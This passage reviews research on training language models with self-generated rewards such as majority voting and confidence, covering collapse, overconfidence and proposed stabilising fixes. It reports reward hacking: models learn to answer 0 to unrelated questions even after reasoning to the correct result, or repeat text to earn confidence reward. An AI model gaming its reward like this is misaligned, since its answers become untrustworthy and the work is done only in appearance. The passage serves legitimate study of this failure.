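In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 competition problems and tracked the share of samples that gave the most common answer. With majority-vote labels, this share rose much faster than with true labels and soon reached its upper limit. Accuracy levelled off around step 125. This is expected with GRPO, since a question has no effect on the update once all its samples agree.

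| Qwen2.5-7B | Before training | Majority-vote labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 7.5% | 22.1% | 62.7% |
| AMC | 33.1% | 52.3% | 82.6% |
| MATH-500 | 59.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |

These runs train on the test problems. The vote never uses the official answers, but the model in the last column trained on them, so its results overstate how much true labels would help on new problems. The AIME result still suggests severe overconfidence, because if agreement ended close to 100%, it exceeded accuracy by nearly 80 percentage points.

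Yang and colleagues also tracked a confidence score based on token probabilities while training Qwen3-8B on AMC problems. The score rose more and more slowly until around step 100, then stopped rising. It is not a probability, so it can't be compared directly with accuracy.

Rahman and colleagues compared self-certainty and majority voting as self-made rewards across several models and subjects, using 1,024 training questions. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, for example, collapsed on mathematics after about 200 steps. Majority voting worked better, but only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra pretraining on mathematical text, kept its gains. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics, performance got worse while the training reward increased, so a rising reward did not mean that the model was learning.

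Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science questions with majority voting, improved at first but collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846 it was giving the same final answer, 0, to unrelated questions. On a question about how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration, it correctly calculated 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. On another, about the maximum speed of a wheel under friction, it derived the right formula, $\tau_0/k$, and again answered 0. It received the full reward of 1.0 on both because all its sampled answers agreed.

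Confidence measured by agreement is 100% on these questions, but accuracy is zero. Changing the temperature can't fix this. The written reasoning still contains the correct results, so the model could still solve these two problems, but after training its final answers no longer matched its reasoning.

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same shortcut. A model trained by majority vote correctly simplifies a nested fraction to 109/33 and adds the numerator and denominator to get 142, then answers 0. A model trained to minimise entropy fails differently on this problem, repeating text until it reaches the length limit. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so it earns a high confidence reward without reaching an answer.

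The three-answer example does not explain why the model ends up giving the same answer to every question. If each question had its own parameters, each would end at its own most popular answer. But a network shares its parameters across questions, and it can get the full reward on all of them by learning to answer 0 every time.

### Why wrong votes can still give useful updates

Shared parameters can also make majority voting work better than the single-question theory predicts. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point out that each training step adds up the updates from a batch of questions. At practical batch sizes, a question's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to that question. A wrong label therefore does little harm by itself, and the overall harm depends on whether the errors from many wrong labels push in the same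 direction.

Let $v_1, \dots, v_B$ be the contributions from $B$ questions, $s$ their typical size and $\rho$ their average alignment, which is zero if they have no direction in common. Then

$$\Bigl\|\sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i\Bigr\|^2 = B s^2\bigl(1 + (B-1)\rho\bigr) .$$

The sum eventually grows in proportion to $B$ if $\rho$ is positive, but only as $\sqrt{B}$, like a random walk, if $\rho$ is zero. Wilson and colleagues measured an alignment of 0.022 for contributions based on true labels, using Qwen3-4B-Base on questions where the majority was right. The alignment of the errors that voting introduced was at most 0.0004 before training, about the same as for a random reward.

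Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong, and each wrong label adds an unaligned error as large as a typical correct contribution. The total error is then 48% as large as the useful update with 15 questions, 26% with 150 and 9% with 1,500. The percentage falls because the errors cancel more fully in a larger batch, even though the labels are no more accurate.

For five Qwen and Llama models, Wilson and colleagues estimate that the expected majority-vote update points in the same direction as the true-label update, within measurement error. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but they estimate that the combined update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them.

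Reward errors that share a common direction do much more damage than random ones. Wilson and colleagues changed about 20% of the true rewards on answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. When they chose the rewards at random, the direction of the expected update did not change. When they instead changed the rewards of the longest correct and shortest incorrect answers, the cosine between the resulting update and the true one fell to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. When they changed about 31% this way, the cosine was −0.13, so training would have moved slightly away from the right answers.

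Rewards for confidence have a similar weakness, because they favour the same kind of response on every question. A self-certainty reward gave a cosine of 0.90 on this model, but only 0.76 to 0.79 on two instruction-tuned Llama models, even after a correction for response length. This may help explain why self-certainty failed more often than voting in Rahman and colleagues' experiments. The habit of answering 0 would also be a shared error, so a larger batch would not cancel it.

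### Twenty steps with and without true labels

Wilson and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each kind of reward, using the same 256 questions per step and 16 answers per question. The table gives results on MATH-500 after 20 steps.

| | Majority-vote reward | True-label reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy of a single answer | 23.7 points | 26.2 points |
| Accuracy of the majority of 64 answers (74.7% at the start) | 77.2% | 84.5% |

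Training with majority voting produced nearly the same gain in the accuracy of a single answer, but improved the majority answer much less. Most of its gain therefore came from the model giving the majority answer more often, as in the three-answer example. Training also corrected some majority answers. Of the 134 hardest problems, 66 had a wrong majority answer at the start, and 13 of these had a right one after training, about three times the rate at which drawing new samples alone would change the majority. Wilson and colleagues did not train on these problems, so the improvement must have come from training on others.

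Confidence rose relative to accuracy. On the training questions, the average vote reward was 9 points higher than the accuracy of single answers at first and 15 points higher by the end. With true labels, the gap stayed at 9 to 10 points. A calibrated model can also have such a gap (it is 12 points at the start of the three-answer example), so the gap does not measure calibration error. There is more direct evidence from steps 8 to 20 that the added agreement did not reflect better answers, because the votes became more concentrated while the majority answer's accuracy stayed flat.

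Twenty steps are too few to rule out the collapses that others observed after hundreds. The errors from different steps were also slightly more alike than chance would produce, so they accumulated a little faster than a random walk. Entropy was again a poor guide, because it rose sharply after step 15 even as the votes became more concentrated. A run can therefore end up behind one trained with true labels even if its updates point in the right direction at every step Wilson and colleagues examined.

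### Making the vote harder to exploit

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues try to stabilise the training loop by taking labels from a source other than the current model's answers to the same question. Their first method paraphrases each question and uses the majority answer to one version as the label for the other. This lowers the reward for habits that depend on a question's wording, but a model that answered 0 to both versions would still receive the full reward.

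The second method takes the labels from a teacher, a copy of the model whose weights are a moving average of the trained model's weights. At the start of training, each step keeps 99% of the teacher's weights and adds 1% of the current model's, so the teacher takes about 69 steps to move halfway towards a changed model. By the end, each step keeps 99.99%, and moving halfway takes about 6,900 steps. If the model suddenly starts making a new error, the labels therefore don't immediately change to reward it.

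Training collapsed on both MATH and DAPO-14k, a set of about 14,000 math problems, when the reward came from majority voting, self-certainty or entropy. The paraphrase method remained stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO-14k, while the slow teacher was stable on both. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base after training on DAPO-14k.

| Reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
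| Before training | 71.2% | 26.2% | 4.6% |
| Self-certainty | 68.4% | 44.8% | 8.9% |
| Majority vote | 73.4% | 64.1% | 9.2% |
| Paraphrased questions | 73.8% | 75.9% | 10.6% |
| Slow teacher | 77.8% | 91.9% | 14.3% |
| True labels | 83.6% | 85.1% | 20.6% |

Training with the slow teacher even beat training with true labels on GSM8K, but not on the harder problems. The starting model solved 71% of the competition problems in MATH-500 but only 26% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K, so part of the gain on GSM8K may come from learning to give answers in the expected form.

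The teacher also has to keep improving. Qwen3-8B-Base reached 88.4% accuracy on GSM8K with a frozen teacher and 94.0% with one that was updated during training. Wilson and colleagues similarly found that labels from the frozen starting model produced much less of the useful update than labels from the current model, although they were nearly as accurate. Labels that change too slowly limit learning, although changing them immediately makes it easier to reinforce a bad habit.

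Another approach uses the reasoning as well as the final answer. Zhang, Yao and colleagues measure how often the intermediate steps of a response make its own final answer more likely than the alternatives. On MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, 82% of the steps in correct responses did this, compared with 24% in incorrect ones. A reward based on this pattern stayed more accurate during training than a majority-vote reward, but the models' final accuracy hardly differed. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 68.2% on MATH-500 with the new reward, 67.8% with majority voting and 67.4% with true labels. A model may also be able to exploit the reward by settling on an answer at the first step, which would earn a perfect score.

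Yang and colleagues instead reduce the updates from questions whose samples contain very few different answers. Combined with confidence-weighted votes, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's average over the three benchmarks from 51.6% to 53.3%. Reducing these updates slows the rise in agreement, but it does so whether the answers are right or wrong.

The starting model may matter more than these changes to the reward. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on worked reasoning for 43,500 mathematics problems before starting the majority-vote loop, and this time the loop improved accuracy. Fine-tuning on only the final solutions to the same problems did not help. Further pretraining on mathematical text increased the gains, but only when combined with the worked reasoning.

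These fixes are mainly meant to protect accuracy, and a model can become overconfident even if its training never collapses. Training with the slow teacher also rewards agreement with a majority answer, so the model's confidence in that answer should keep rising.

### Revising answers without retraining

Most of the self-improvement rounds in Huang, Li, Liu and Cheng's *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) are repeated prompting. The model receives its previous answer, criticises it and writes a new one, while its weights stay the same. The paper is often cited as evidence that ECE rises over repeated rounds of self-improvement, but any rise in confidence in these rounds comes from the text in the prompt and disappears when the next question starts without that text. Self-training changes the weights, so the change carries over to every later question.

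The paper also includes fine-tuning, but on an existing dataset of refined answers rather than on targets the model produces anew in each round. Its results therefore can't show how calibration changes when a model trains repeatedly on its own outputs.

Huang, Li, Liu and Cheng also ask whether to calibrate a model before, after or between rounds of improvement, but they give different answers in their abstract and introduction. Calibrating only at the start is risky in self-training because a temperature fitted to one model may be wrong for the next, as the drift in Sumit and colleagues' standard loop showed. Calibrating the final model avoids this problem. Calibrating between rounds as well makes sense if the loop uses confidence to choose its training data, because the correction can then change what the next model learns.
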